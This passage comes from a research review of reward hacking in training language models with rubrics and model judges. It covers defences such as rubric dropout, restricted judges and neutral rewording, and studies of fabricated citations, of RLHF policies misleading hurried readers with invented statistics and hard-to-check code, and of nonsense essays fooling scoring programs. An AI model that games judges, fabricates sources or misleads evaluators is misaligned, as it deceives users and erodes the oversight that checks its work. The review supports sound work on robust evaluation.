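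More generally, before GRPO divides by the standard deviation, dropout at rate f multiplies a text's average advantage by 1 − f. It doesn't change which texts are ahead on average, so any benefit must come from the randomness. If the program keeps or drops each criterion independently, the variance it adds is

variance = f(1 − f) × sum of (lead on each criterion)²

Here a lead is the criterion's weight times the text's difference from the group average. If f is 0.5, a text that leads by 4 on one criterion has a variance of 0.25 × 16 = 4, while a text that leads by 1 on each of four criteria has the same total lead but a variance of 1. Random variation slows learning, so dropout might hold back exploits of a single criterion more than broad improvements. *Rubric Dropout* offers this as an intuition but doesn't establish that it is the mechanism.

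The experiments used GPT-4o-mini as the training judge. Claude Sonnet 4.6, a stronger judge from another company, graded answers to separate questions with separate rubrics. The table gives its average scores late in training, between steps 400 and 600.

| Model size and subject | No dropout | 30% dropout | 50% dropout |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 billion, medicine | 28.2 | 29.2 | 30.1 |
| 8 billion, science | 50.4 | 56.8 | 57.4 |
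| 4 billion, medicine | 23.2 | 23.9 | 26.2 |
| 4 billion, science | 41.6 | 47.0 | 43.7 |
| 1.7 billion, medicine | 16.3 | 18.0 | 16.3 |
| 1.7 billion, science | 34.4 | 36.8 | 37.8 |

Dropout had little effect on the best score each run reached, but it slowed the decline afterwards. In science, the largest model's score fell 21.5 points from its peak without dropout and 16.4 points with 50 percent dropout. The two runs had similar training rewards, at 94.8 and 95.7.

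Nearly all these figures come from single runs, but the researchers trained the 4-billion-parameter model in medicine twice with 50 percent dropout. The first run scored 26.2 and the second 23.1, about the same as without dropout. The small gains in medicine could therefore be chance. The gains of more than 6 points for the largest model in science are harder to attribute to chance.

The science results also give some evidence about substance. Adding 50 percent dropout raised the share of criteria that the largest model met from 41.9 to 55.9 percent for comparisons and from 52.4 to 64.8 percent for limitations, but only from 59.5 to 63.4 percent for examples. However, answers from late in the run without dropout consisted largely of repeated headings and placeholder lists, and all of them hit the length limit. Some of the gain may therefore come from avoiding this collapse rather than from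 better reasoning.

Near-duplicate criteria weaken dropout. If two criteria both reward clear organization, dropping each independently half the time still leaves at least one in place three quarters of the time. Block dropout groups similarly worded criteria and removes them together. It beat ordinary dropout by 0.8 to 2.8 points in the six comparisons reported. The 2.8-point difference depends on which runs one compares, because the better of the two ordinary dropout runs in that setting beat both block dropout runs.

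*Rubric Dropout* also tested the opposite idea, giving more weight to the criteria on which a group's answers differ most. This lowered the largest model's late score in medicine from 28.2 to 27.0. The result seems to conflict with Shao and colleagues' choice to keep the criteria whose marks vary most, but their method also writes new criteria as the policy changes, and a 1.2-point difference between single runs is too small to be conclusive.

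### Limiting what the judge can see

In *Reinforcement Learning with Robust Rubric Rewards*, Yu, Wang and colleagues (2026) change how the judge marks each criterion. They train a model to answer questions about images, where a program can check some parts of an answer but not others. If a criterion concerns a definite value, such as the time on a clock, a language model copies that value from the answer and a program compares it with the correct one. The language model doesn't see the correct value, so it can't fill it in when the answer leaves it out. A judge marks the remaining criteria using a written reference. It isn't shown the image, because it might use the image to work out the answer itself.

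This separation would probably have stopped the placeholder exploit in Salimi and colleagues' experiment, because a model that had to extract the policy's idea before seeing the target paper would have had nothing to copy into the placeholder. The researchers instead addressed the exploit with a panel of debating models.

Yu and colleagues also set the reward to zero if an answer fails any essential criterion, so extra details can't make up for a serious error. Across three training datasets, their models averaged 77.7 to 78.2 on 15 benchmarks, compared with 76.4 to 77.4 for models rewarded only for correct final answers. A program checks the fixed-form answers in these benchmarks, so the scores are largely independent of the training judge. But the comparison runs had no rubric, so the gain could come from the rubric itself rather than from the restrictions on the judge.

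In a separate test to isolate the effect of the restrictions, the researchers constructed 1,000 bad answers of four types and measured how often the judge gave them credit. The table leaves out irrelevant answers, which rarely earned credit in any version.

| Version of the judge | No final answer | Plausible but wrong | Written to fool the judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| All restrictions in place | 11.5% | 5.6% | 18.0% |
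| Judge can see the image | 14.1% | 6.6% | 18.7% |
| Judge can see the correct values | 15.7% | 7.5% | 22.4% |
| No check by a program | 15.1% | 7.1% | 21.2% |

Every version was about 95 percent accurate on ordinary answers, so testing a judge only on those would miss these weaknesses. We don't know how much damage the extra errors would do in training, because the researchers did not train policies with the weaker versions.

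This approach could cover only a small part of a philosophical rubric. A program could catch an invented Kant quotation by searching the cited book for it, but it would have no correct answer to check against when an essay claims that an objection succeeds.

### Scoring a neutrally reworded text

In *TIGER*, Gu, Lin and colleagues (2026) train an 8-billion-parameter model to propose research ideas that suit a particular researcher, and they base its main score on plain-language rewrites of the ideas rather than its own wording. Two PhD researchers and three language models each rated 2,000 ideas, and a separate reward model learned to predict each rater's preferences. During training, the model writes eight ideas per request. Another model rewrites each one, with instructions to remove hype and unsupported certainty without changing the scientific content, and the reward model scores the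 rewrite.

reward = taste score − five quality penalties − format penalty − length penalty

The quality penalties cover faithfulness to earlier work, novelty, feasibility, significance and coherence. A judge scores each from 0 to 4, and the penalty is (4 − score) ÷ 4. The length penalty is zero up to 2,000 characters, then rises linearly to 2 at 4,000 characters. Suppose an idea in the required format has a taste score of 4.6, quality scores of 4, 3, 3, 2 and 4, and a length of 2,500 characters. Its quality penalties add up to 1.0 and its length penalty is 0.5, so the reward is 4.6 − 1.0 − 0.5 = 3.1.

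Persuasive wording can still help in one place, the quality judge's score, because that judge reads the original text. The judge is instructed not to reward jargon or mere claims of novelty, but it may not always follow those instructions.

To test the rewording step, Gu and colleagues trained another policy with a reward model that scored ideas in their original wording. The language model GPT-5.6 Terra chose the full method's idea in 45 of 76 comparisons (59.2 percent). If the two policies were equally good, a split at least this uneven would occur about one time in seven, so the evidence that rewording helped is weak.

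This reward was also meant to capture Terra's preferences, so the test doesn't measure quality independently of those preferences. People might judge differently, since the reward model trained on Terra's ratings agreed with the two PhD researchers on only 67 and 62 percent of pairs of ideas. When these researchers compared ideas from their own policies with ideas from GPT-4.1, an older model, they preferred their policies' ideas in 19 and 17 of 30 cases. They didn't judge the version without rewording.

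Rewording a philosophical essay such as Essay A could remove its confident tone, but the essay's reply would still only repeat the thesis. A rewriter might also accidentally improve the argument, for instance by supplying a missing premise while clarifying a sentence. Gu and colleagues acknowledge that further work should check whether rewriting preserves content.

### Exploits that nobody has listed

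One objection is that these methods block only the exploits developers already know about, and that the policy will find new ones. This objection applies to some of the methods more than others.

| Method | What it changes | What it could block |
|---|---|---|
| Added criteria | The rubric | The faults that the criteria name |
| Rubrics that change during training | The rubric | Faults that a language model notices in the policy's samples |
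| Dropout | Which parts of the rubric count | Exploits that depend on one or a few criteria |
| Mechanical checks and hidden answers | The judge's task and what it sees | Credit for content that the judge supplied itself |
| Neutral rewording | The text that the reward model reads | Persuasive wording |

He and colleagues give no evidence about exploits beyond the ones they named. Gu and colleagues' results suggest that blocking one broad class of exploits is not enough. When they kept the rewording but removed the quality judge, Terra preferred the full method in 69 of 76 comparisons. Ideas optimized only for predicted taste were evidently much worse, even though hype did not raise their reward.

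Rezaei and colleagues come closest to testing the objection, because one of their comparison runs adds a fixed list of general requirements. Criteria written during training beat this list by about 10 points on AlpacaEval, but the lead shrank to between 0.1 and 1.2 points after adjusting for length. Dropout needs no list of exploits, and its advantage for the largest model lasted through two passes over the training data. Quality still peaked and then declined, so the policy was finding ways to raise the reward without improving its answers.

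Developers can also search for exploits before training begins. In *RubricArmor* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a language model writes a bad answer that meets every criterion in a rubric. In one example, the answer correctly names Paris as the capital of France but places it in Asia. If the judge gives the answer full marks and a second judge confirms the defect, another model revises the rubric to catch it. This repeats for up to seven rounds.

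Yang and colleagues measured how often a rubric gave the better of two answers the higher score. Accuracy averaged 70.1 percent for rubrics written directly from the prompt, 72.8 percent when the model wrote test answers without trying to exploit the rubric, and 77.1 percent after the full process. Policies trained on the revised rubrics did best in 13 of 15 settings. These results support looking for exploits in advance, but the search finds only defects that the second judge detects. For the rubric on promising, the attacking model might well write something like Essay A, but the process would then improve the rubric only if the second judge detected that the objection gives no reason.

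A stricter test would combine these methods with the planted biases that Wang and colleagues used. One team would plant a bias in the judge without telling the team that designs the protection. Comparing training runs with and without the protection would then show whether it works against an exploit its designers did not anticipate.

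## Studies of released models and of human readers

Experiments that change a reward require training a model at least twice. It is cheaper to study models that developers have already released, or to ask people to read a model's texts and record what they approve of. Human verdicts also matter because developers train reward models on them and treat them as the final test of whether a proxy reward worked.

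### Fabricated citations before and after post-training

A fabricated citation looks like a source but has no substance, and in principle anyone can look it up. In *Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?*, Naboulsi (2026) measured how often models invent citations before and after post-training, the stages that turn a base model, which only continues text, into an assistant. Naboulsi registered the hypotheses and statistical tests before querying any model, so the results could not influence the choice of analysis.

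The 900 questions cover US federal case law, academic literature and medicine. In each subject, 100 questions concern well-known works, 100 concern real works with only 2 to 49 citations, and 100 concern works that do not exist. Three families of open models were tested, two built on Llama 3.1 and one on OLMo 2. Each family has four checkpoints: the base model, a version trained to imitate example answers, a version trained on preferences between answers, and the final release. Each checkpoint answered every question under four prompts, for a total of 43,200 answers. Database searches and a language model with web access then classified each citation as real, fabricated or unverifiable.

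An answer counted as fabricated if at least one of its citations was. For obscure works, the estimated rate rose from 4.8 percent in base models to 56.7 percent in the final ones. Much of this gap exists because base models rarely cite anything. The OLMo base model gave a citation in 5 percent of its answers, compared with 76 percent for the final version. Including more citations in an answer also raises the rate, even if each citation is no more likely to be fake. If each citation independently has a 30 percent chance of being fake, an answer with three citations has a chance of 1 − 0.7³, or about 66 percent, of counting as fabricated.

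Naboulsi also changed the prompt while leaving the models alone, which gives clearer evidence of cause:

| Prompt | Base models | Post-trained models |
|---|---|---|
| Question only | 9.0% | 34.2% |
| Question with a request for at least two citations | 0.8% | 73.7% |
| Change | −8.3 points | +39.5 points |

The two changes differ by 47.8 points. Longer answers have room for more citations, so another prompt asked for a similarly long answer without mentioning sources. Post-trained models then fabricated in about 45 percent of answers, roughly 28 points lower than when asked for citations, so length alone can't explain the effect.

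Naboulsi later added three checkpoints, and one of them, the base version of Qwen2.5-72B, fabricated more often when asked for citations (71.7 percent, up from 47.8), so the fall among base models is not a general result. With all 15 checkpoints, the difference was 41.5 points, and the rise among post-trained models was almost the same as before.

To test whether a careless reward would favour this behaviour, Naboulsi trained a preference model on four surface features: the number of citations, their format, and how plausible their authors and venues looked. The preference model had no information about whether a citation was real. It compared pairs of answers from the OLMo base model and the final version, and chose the final version's answer 86 percent of the time. Among pairs with equal numbers of citations, that fell to 51.6 percent, which is close to chance. The preference model therefore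 responded to the number of citations and hardly at all to how scholarly they looked. A reward like this would favour the model that fabricates more, but the result doesn't show that the developers of these models used one.

Naboulsi's main prediction failed. Naboulsi reasoned that if models fabricate citations because training rewards it, fabrication should rise most steeply for obscure works, where a real citation exists but the model is unlikely to remember it. The odds of fabrication grew by a factor of about 2.4 with each stage of training, but the additional factor for obscure works relative to well-known ones was only 1.09 (95 percent confidence interval 0.98 to 1.21). Naboulsi had planned for 23 checkpoints but ran 12, which gave a 73 percent chance of detecting an effect of the predicted size. With 15 checkpoints, that chance was 83 percent and the estimate moved to 0.93, slightly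 opposite to the prediction. This is evidence against the idea that post-trained models fabricate selectively where the incentive is greatest. It is weaker evidence against the idea that fabrication comes from a reward that simply counts citations, because that reward creates the same incentive for every question.

Naboulsi also acknowledges a simpler explanation, that post-trained models follow instructions. A model told to give two citations will give two, whether or not it knows any. Consistent with this explanation, the share of answers containing any citation dropped from 68 to 32 percent when the models were told in another prompt that uncertainty was better than a wrong citation.

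The timing of the increase also fits the reward-hacking explanation poorly. The odds of fabrication were already about 10 times the base model's after the first stage of post-training, in which the model imitates example answers and receives no reward. They were about 17 times the base model's after each of the next two stages. Rewards could still have contributed indirectly to the early increase if the example answers came from models that had learned from such rewards. Only an experiment that changes the reward during training could settle whether rewards caused the increase.

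The measurements have substantial error. Naboulsi alone labelled the citations used to check the automatic classification, so nobody knows how often a second annotator would have disagreed. On 150 citations, weighted to represent the whole set, the classification matched these labels about 72 percent of the time. One step, which accepted database matches without further review, was right in only 12 of 20 cases. Naboulsi had a language model recheck 6,852 citations accepted this way. Without that correction, the 47.8-point difference would have been 33.5 points. Partway through the work, the language model also became more likely to call citations fabricated, though Naboulsi found no sign that this affected some training stages more than others. The direction of the main results therefore seems much more reliable than the exact percentages.

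### Whether readers reward citations

People can also reward citations without checking them. In *Search Arena*, Miroyan, Wu and colleagues (2025) collected about 12,000 votes from members of the public who compared answers from two models with web search. Users tended to prefer answers with more citations. For about 800 conversations, a language model checked whether each cited page supported the claim attached to it. Irrelevant citations were associated with winning votes almost as strongly as supporting ones (coefficients of 0.27 and 0.29, where zero means no association). A reward model trained on such votes could easily learn to favor answers with more citations, even irrelevant ones.

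*On the Role of Citations in Preference Data* (Hou, Daumé and colleagues, 2026) reports a different pattern in 12,249 comparisons of scientific answers by 102 researchers who had access to the cited sources. An answer with one standard deviation more citations than its rival was 3.5 percentage points less likely to win, while one that drew on a wider range of sources was 1.8 points more likely to win. In a separate set of 169 comparisons by PhD-level annotators, mismatches between the citations in the text and the reference list lowered an answer's chance of winning by about 10 points. None of the four language models that judged the same pairs penalised these mismatches as heavily.

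The two studies' results could differ even if experts check citations no more than the public does. A reader can notice a mismatched reference list without opening a source, and someone with access to the sources may not consult them. The studies also used different statistics. Hou and colleagues estimated the effect of citation count while holding the variety of sources fixed, so a higher count in their analysis mostly means citing the same works more often. Researchers might dislike that repetition and still be impressed by a long list of different sources. Both studies report only correlations, so the preferred answers may have had other qualities that the analyses missed.

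### Readers with three minutes to decide

Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, tested whether training on human approval, through reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), makes errors harder to spot.

In one task, a model received a question about a long passage, chose between two answers and argued for its choice. Thirty-five readers, mostly teachers, writers, editors and students, could read the passage and had three minutes to decide which answer was right. They earned $3 for a correct decision and $1.50 for a wrong one. In the other task, ten students of computing or electronics had ten minutes to decide whether a program was correct, and they could run it on their own tests. The readers did not know whether the model had produced an output before or after reinforcement learning.

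For the questions, the researchers used two reward models in separate runs. One was trained on human ratings of arguments about such passages, and the other on general votes on chatbot answers. For programming, they rewarded a program if it passed the problem's two easiest tests, because a pilot study had shown that people mostly write a few simple tests.

| Task and reward | Change in approval | Wrong verdicts by readers | Wrong outputs that readers approved |
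|---|---|---|---|
| Questions, ratings of arguments | +6.0 points | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Questions, general votes | +9.4 points | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Programming, two easiest tests | +14.3 points | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

The outputs were hardly more correct after training. When the trained model chose a wrong answer, it defended that answer more consistently, sometimes with invented statistics that readers found convincing. Its incorrect programs were harder to read, and some passed every test the readers wrote. Lack of effort doesn't explain the readers' errors, because they used the full three minutes on the questions both before and after the model was trained, and they spent slightly longer on the trained model's programs. In a further run, Wen and colleagues rewarded true correctness instead. That model gave more correct outputs, and its mistakes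 misled readers far less often, so the problem seems to have come from the flawed rewards rather than from reinforcement learning in general.

The passages averaged about 5,000 tokens, or perhaps 3,700 words. Reading one at 250 words a minute takes about 15 minutes, so the readers only had time to look for relevant parts. People without a time limit had established the correct answers. The experiment therefore measures which of the model's errors hurried readers miss, and a careful reader might have caught many of them.

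### Bugs in the training setup

Lukas Fluri, Aaryan Chandna and Micah Carroll tried to build on this work and found serious problems with the training, which they describe in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?* (ICLR Blogposts). When they reran the original code for the passage questions, each trained model gave the same letter, either A or B, about 98 percent of the time.

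The code turned out to cut each passage to fewer than 500 tokens before showing it to the policy. According to GPT-4o, 86 to 88 percent of the shortened passages did not contain enough information to answer the question. The reward models received the question, the two answers and the policy's argument, but no passage. Because the policy usually couldn't find the right answer and the reward models couldn't have recognized it, training could do little except make the arguments sound better.

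Fluri and colleagues repeated the run that used general votes, but gave both models the full passage. They also replaced Llama 2 with Llama 3.1 and had the policy reason before answering. Accuracy rose from 49 to 72 percent, whereas in the original experiment it had stayed near 50. To isolate the effect of the passages, they then went back to the shortened and missing passages but kept the new model. Accuracy stayed close to chance, so most of the improvement depended on access to the text.

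They report no reward hacking in this last run because they count it only when accuracy falls while the reward rises. The run counts as reward hacking under the broader definition, which includes stalled quality, because the reward rose and accuracy barely moved. They did not show the run's answers to human readers, so it is unknown whether the wrong answers had become more persuasive.

The criticism does not change the fact that readers in the 2024 experiment approved more wrong answers after training, and nobody has repeated that part of the study. But the passage experiments no longer support the claim that ordinary training causes this. The original researchers replied that they withheld the passage deliberately, because human raters often can't check long sources either. This reasonably defends the reward model's limits, although the paper never mentioned those limits. Hiding most of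 the passage from the policy is harder to defend, since a developer who wanted correct answers would avoid doing so.

Fluri and colleagues did not run a repaired version of the programming experiment, so they neither confirmed nor refuted its result. In the original, about 30 percent of the problem descriptions were cut off, and a tight limit on output length may have encouraged dense, unreadable code. The reward also had a gap like those in rubrics, because it checked only the easiest requirements and the policy learned to meet those.

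The faulty setup is itself informative about tasks without an answer key, because a judge that scores citations without opening the sources is in much the same position as a reward model without the passage. Together, the original and repaired runs suggest that a policy can earn reward by being right when both it and the judge can consult the evidence. If neither can, the policy may learn only to sound right.

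### Research ideas before and after someone carries them out

Even a careful expert may lack the evidence to judge a research idea, because nobody has done the research yet. In *The Ideation–Execution Gap*, Si, Hashimoto and Yang (2025) measured how much expert ratings change once the work is complete. They started from an earlier study in which experts rated ideas for prompting language models. Other experts had written some of the ideas, and a system built on Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a 2024 model, had written the rest. The reviewers rated the AI ideas higher.

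The researchers recruited 43 people to carry out 19 human ideas and 24 AI ideas. Each participant chose topics and received a random idea on one of those topics, without learning who had written it. Participants could adjust details such as datasets but not the proposed method. They spent an average of 103 hours on the experiments and a short paper. Then 58 reviewers, who also did not know where the ideas came from, rated the finished projects on the same 1-to-10 scale.

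| Rating | Human ideas, before → after | AI ideas, before → after |
|---|---|---|
| Novelty | 4.91 → 4.90 | 5.78 → 4.73 |
| Excitement | 4.40 → 4.48 | 5.65 → 3.90 |
| Effectiveness | 4.83 → 4.78 | 6.00 → 4.13 |
| Overall | 4.60 → 3.97 | 5.38 → 3.41 |

If reviewers were just harsher on completed papers than on proposals, both groups' scores should have fallen by about the same amount, but the AI ideas' scores fell significantly more on all four ratings. The human ideas scored higher afterwards, but there were only 43 projects, with one average score each, so the difference could be due to chance. The study gives good evidence that the AI ideas' early lead was misleading, but only weak evidence that the human ideas were better.

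The reviewers' comments help explain the drop. One AI proposal included a study with native speakers of several languages, which a reviewer of the proposal singled out as a possible major contribution. The person who carried out the project replaced the native speakers with a language model to save time and money, and a later reviewer criticized the lack of human evaluation. Si and colleagues found six AI ideas with this kind of change, but excluding them did not alter the conclusions. More often, reviewers who saw the results criticized weak performance, missing comparisons with existing methods and high computing requirements, which reviewers of the proposals had hardly mentioned.

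Si and colleagues didn't test any model trained on a proxy reward, so their study can't show what such training does. But it casts doubt on a common way of evaluating that training, which is to have experts rate ideas that nobody has carried out. Salimi and colleagues, for example, found that experts gave their trained model's untested ideas higher ratings for novelty and effectiveness. The study by Si and colleagues also covers only prompting techniques and an older model, and newer models may propose experiments that are easier to do.

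Even experts may not predict results in their own field well. *Predicting Empirical AI Research Outcomes with Language Models* (2025) tests how well people and models can tell which of two research ideas will perform better on a set of benchmarks. The researchers trained GPT-4.1 on 6,000 pairs with known results and gave it a tool for finding related papers. On ideas about language processing, it chose correctly 64.4 percent of the time, far more often than the human experts. The researchers suggest using it as a reward for models that propose ideas. Such a reward would at least be based on real outcomes, but at this accuracy it would rank more than a third of the pairs wrongly.

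### Expert preferences for rubric-trained research plans

The best evidence from human readers in favour of a rubric reward comes from *Training AI Co-Scientists Using Rubric Rewards* (Goel, Hazra and colleagues, 2025). They trained a 30-billion-parameter model to write research plans for goals taken from published papers. Another language model extracted a goal from each paper, along with ten requirements that a good plan should meet. One goal was to improve the documentation that models use to operate software tools. During training, a copy of the untrained model graded the plans. It counted a requirement as met only if the relevant part of the plan violated none of seven general guidelines on matters such as vagueness, overlooked flaws and unnecessary cost. Plans longer than 750 words incurred a penalty.

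The requirements used for this reward come from completed studies, so they can include needs that the original researchers discovered only while doing the work. In a separate rating, experts considered 84 percent of the requirements at least necessary for a good plan.

For the main comparison, 25 machine learning experts compared plans from the trained and untrained models for 100 goals. Three experts assessed each pair, with 45 minutes for each comparison. They preferred the trained model's plan in 70 percent of assessments, and its average score rose from 7.31 to 7.89 out of 10. The detailed preferences were less uniform:

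| Question | Trained model preferred |
|---|---|
| Which plan better addresses the requirements? | 77.1% |
| Which proposes a more thorough and robust investigation? | 72.5% |
| Which would lead to better research outcomes? | 73.4% |
| Which makes it clearer what to do? | 43.7% |
| Which is more feasible, with less needless complexity? | 36.4% |

The experts had far more time than the readers in the passage experiment, and the word limit kept the trained model from winning by writing longer plans. Their preference is good evidence that the plans improved in ways a specialist can see, but weaker evidence that the plans would work, because Goel and colleagues did not carry any of them out. To answer the question about research outcomes, the experts had to make the same kind of prediction that proved wrong for the AI ideas in the study by Si and colleagues.

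That earlier result doesn't imply that the preference would reverse, because models wrote both plans in each pair and both might look worse by a similar amount once someone tried them. The trained model's weakness in feasibility is still a concern, because needless complexity does much more harm in the laboratory than on paper. This weakness also resembles a result in medicine, where rubric training added required content and buried the main advice.

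The training curves show that the experts judged a favourable checkpoint. The grader's scores rose throughout training, but after about step 120 they began to diverge from those of Claude Sonnet 4, a stronger model that had helped choose the requirements for each goal but whose grades of the plans did not count toward the reward. Later plans also contained more unnecessary detail. Goel and colleagues therefore stopped at step 100, which protected the model behind the 70 percent figure from some of the overoptimization.

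Claude Sonnet 4, the stronger model, also identified the problem the experts complained about most. It rated the plans as increasingly inefficient in cost and effort, while the training grader rated them as improving. This supports using a second, stronger grader to find trends, but such graders were unreliable on individual plans. A panel of three stronger models agreed with the experts only modestly, at 0.30 on a scale where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement.

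### When a human verdict measures substance

How long readers need to check a text depends on the question. Three minutes may be enough to see whether an argument contradicts itself but far too little to compare it with a long passage. Training on quick approval is therefore risky even when the raters are competent and honest, because it rewards the policy for removing the faults that people notice quickly and leaves the errors that take longest to find.

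Extra time helps only if the reader has something to check against. In Si and colleagues' study, reviewers of completed projects spent a median of 45 minutes on each one, the same time that Goel and colleagues allotted for comparing two plans. But the project reviewers had experimental results that had taken someone else about a hundred hours to produce, and that no one could have learned by rereading a proposal.

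Readers also need the right skill and a reason to use it. An excellent researcher can be poor at predicting which method will win, so an expert's verdict on soundness and prediction of success deserve different amounts of trust. Someone choosing between two chatbot answers may be able to open the citations but have no reason to. Paying readers for correct verdicts gives them a reason, but it requires a known answer. For an open-ended essay, a developer could pay readers for specific errors that a second reader confirms.

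Philosophical essays are easier to check than research plans in one respect, because much of the evidence is on the page. But a single overall preference combines judgments about whether the objections address the argument, whether the essay reports its sources correctly and whether its premises are true. Developers would learn more by asking readers for each judgment separately, along with the sentence in the essay that justifies it.

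## Tests of whether a judge responds to the argument or to its style

Researchers can test what an automatic judge responds to without having to train a policy. They give it texts that are well written but poorly argued, or the reverse, and compare its scores with experts' scores. Testing organizations ran early experiments of this kind on programs that grade student essays.

### Fooling the essay-scoring programs

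Ellis Page, who developed automated essay scoring in the 1960s, called the quality a grader cares about a "trin" and its measurable stand-in a "prox". Perelman (2020) argues in *The BABEL Generator and E-Rater* that scoring programs had hardly advanced beyond measuring proxes fifty years later. E-rater, a program from the American testing organization ETS, measured vocabulary by the length and rarity of the words, and development by the number and average length of the paragraphs. Its developers weighted its measures to match human scores as closely as possible on a large collection of student essays. Its agreement with human readers on ordinary essays was therefore expected, and was little evidence of how well it would score essays by people who knew what it measured.

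For *Stumping E-Rater*, a 2001 ETS study, Powers, Burstein and colleagues invited specialists in writing, linguistics, language testing and software to write essays that e-rater would score higher or lower than they deserved. According to *Machine Scoring Fails the Test*, a 2013 position statement by the National Council of Teachers of English, human readers came within one point of each other 92 percent of the time, while e-rater came within one point of the readers 65 percent of the time. On a six-point scale, two graders who picked scores at random would agree that closely 44 percent of the time.

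E-rater scored essays too high more often than too low. It gave its top score of 6 to some essays that repeated whole paragraphs, and to some that borrowed key phrases from the question but agreed with the question instead of analysing it. Essays with subtle transitions or frequent literary allusions scored lower than they deserved.

To test a judge on essays with no argument, Perelman and three students wrote BABEL, a program that turns one to three keywords into a meaningless essay full of long, rare words. One sentence reads "Gravity catalyzes brains to transmit pendulums to remuneration." Perelman submitted 38 of these essays to a service that used e-rater to score practice essays for the GRE, a graduate school admission test. All scored between 4 and 6, with 16 receiving a 6. Of those 16, 14 were between 950 and 999 words long, just under the limit. Perelman reached that length by shuffling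 together the paragraphs of two essays generated from the same keywords.

ETS responded to both studies with detectors. In a later chapter with the same title, Powers, Burstein and colleagues (2014) report that newer versions of e-rater flag repetitive essays and send them to human raters. ETS researchers also built a flag for BABEL's essays. Perelman replies that no student could run BABEL during an exam, but students can memorize rare words and pad their paragraphs, which the flag would probably miss. The newer e-rater still gave BABEL's essays moderate to high scores, and almost all 5s on one type of task, so nonsense that the flag misses could still score well.

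A current language model is unlikely to give full marks to a sentence about gravity and pendulums. It is more likely to overrate text that is fluent, on topic and subtly wrong. To find such text, researchers need arguments that experts have already rated.

### Rating an argument without settling the conclusion

Cooper and colleagues built their dataset for this purpose. The version in their paper contains 951 critiques of 442 positions on subjects such as ethics, decision theory, politics and AI safety. Models wrote about half of the critiques. By 2026 the dataset had grown to 1,461 critiques of 560 positions, according to Epoch AI, a research group that tracks progress in AI.

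The dataset is based on the idea that arguments are easier to rate than conclusions. Cooper and colleagues offer no theoretical proof of this, but they point out that although philosophers have settled few of their large debates, both sides often agree on which arguments are important, and textbooks mostly teach those arguments.

The raters score each critique from 0 to 1 on seven measures:

| Measure | What the rater estimates |
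|---|---|
| Centrality | How much the position would suffer if the claims under attack were false |
| Strength | How far the critique refutes those claims |
| Correctness | What share of the critique is true |
| Clarity | Whether a patient reader can pin down what it argues |
| Dead weight | What share of the text contributes nothing to an argument |
| Single issue | Whether it concentrates on one point |
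| Overall | How good it is, all things considered |

Multiplying a critique's strength by its centrality estimates how much of the position it refutes. Suppose a position holds that X and Y each have an independent 50 percent chance of being true and that either one would establish Z, giving Z a 75 percent chance. A critique that completely refutes X has a strength of 1. It lowers the chance of Z from 75 to 50 percent, a reduction of a third, so its centrality is about 0.33 and the product is also about 0.33.

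Under the instructions, raters give no credit for several surface features. A complaint that the position ignores "nuanced complexities" counts for nothing unless the critique names them, and an appeal to what most philosophers think does not make a critique stronger. A critique that merely disagrees should score low. The objection in Essay A on promising only reports that some people put consequences first, so it would earn almost nothing, although an ordinary rubric gave it full credit for being there.

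### Aunt Dahlia and the hidden "ought"

Many philosophers hold that purely factual premises can't entail a moral conclusion. One position in the dataset claims to have done it:

1. Aunt Dahlia believes that Bertie morally ought to marry Madeline.
2. Everything Aunt Dahlia believes is true.
3. Therefore, Bertie morally ought to marry Madeline.

The argument is valid and, according to the position, both premises are factual. The objection in one critique, that premise 1 already contains an "ought", is mistaken because premise 1 only reports a belief. "Aunt Dahlia believes that the moon is made of cheese" makes no claim about the moon, and someone who rejects all of morality can likewise accept premise 1. Three experts gave this critique overall ratings of 0, 0 and 0.05.

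According to another critique, the "ought" is in premise 2. The argument works only if that premise implies that we ought to do whatever Aunt Dahlia thinks we ought to do, which is a moral claim. The same experts rated this critique 0.95, 1 and 1.

The two critiques open in almost the same words. Both concede that the argument is valid, both object that a premise contains a hidden moral claim, and both received full marks for centrality. A judge that looked only for a clear, focused objection to a named premise would reward them equally. To tell them apart, the judge has to work out what each premise asserts.

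Claude Opus 4, a 2025 model from Anthropic, rated the mistaken critique of premise 1 at 0.9. In its reasoning, the model wrote that the premise is grammatically descriptive, which is the reason to reject the critique, but then asserted that the premise has hidden moral content anyway and called the critique "devastating". Cooper and colleagues count this among the model's largest errors but say it is fairly typical in kind, since the model reached a wrong conclusion without much thought. They found that techniques such as showing a model examples first could make it reason more thoroughly and avoid some of these failures.

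### How closely experts and models agree

To compare two sets of ratings, Cooper and colleagues take the absolute gap on each measure and add the gaps up with these weights:

difference = 0.5 × overall + 0.2 × (strength × centrality) + 0.1 × clarity + 0.1 × correctness + 0.05 × dead weight + 0.05 × single issue

If the human rater finds a critique too unclear to follow, only clarity and the overall rating count, half each. On the mistaken critique of premise 1, Opus 4 and Cooper differed by 0.9 on the overall rating, 0.9 on the product and 1 on correctness. With weights of 0.5, 0.2 and 0.1, the total difference is 0.45 + 0.18 + 0.10 = 0.73. No two of the experts differed by more than 0.07.

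Experts differ more on a typical critique. Cooper rated almost the whole dataset, and three colleagues each rated part of it. The table compares their ratings, and those of GPT-5, with Cooper's first ratings of the same critiques. GPT-5 was the best of the models tested in 2025.

| Second expert | Critiques | Expert's difference from Cooper | GPT-5's difference from Cooper |
|---|---|---|---|
| Oesterheld | 209 | 0.139 | 0.208 |
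| Kastner | 127 | 0.159 | 0.204 |
| Nguyen | 103 | 0.151 | 0.211 |

In a further test, four experts rated the same 52 critiques and two others rated some of them. They then met for seven or eight hours to discuss their disagreements, and were told not to change a rating merely because others disagreed. The experts' first ratings differed from the final average by 0.081 to 0.127, and their final ratings by 0.058 to 0.069. GPT-5's ratings differed from that average by 0.169. The experts' differences are slightly understated because each expert's own ratings are part of the average.

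Most of the large disagreements arose because raters read a position or a critique differently, or disagreed about how much detail a refutation needs. Raters often had trouble with a vague critique that seemed to be heading towards a good point, particularly when a model had written it and the next sentences showed that the model had not understood the point. Mahmoud and colleagues found a similar fault in judges used in training, which treated unstated content as stated.

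Only three disagreements of more than 0.3 remained after the discussion. One concerned the claim that poverty doesn't reduce freedom because only active interference does. The critique was that if one person is born without legs and another has theirs removed at birth by the government, it is strange to call only the second unfree to walk. The overall ratings ranged from 0.35 to 0.78, depending largely on how compelling each rater found the comparison.

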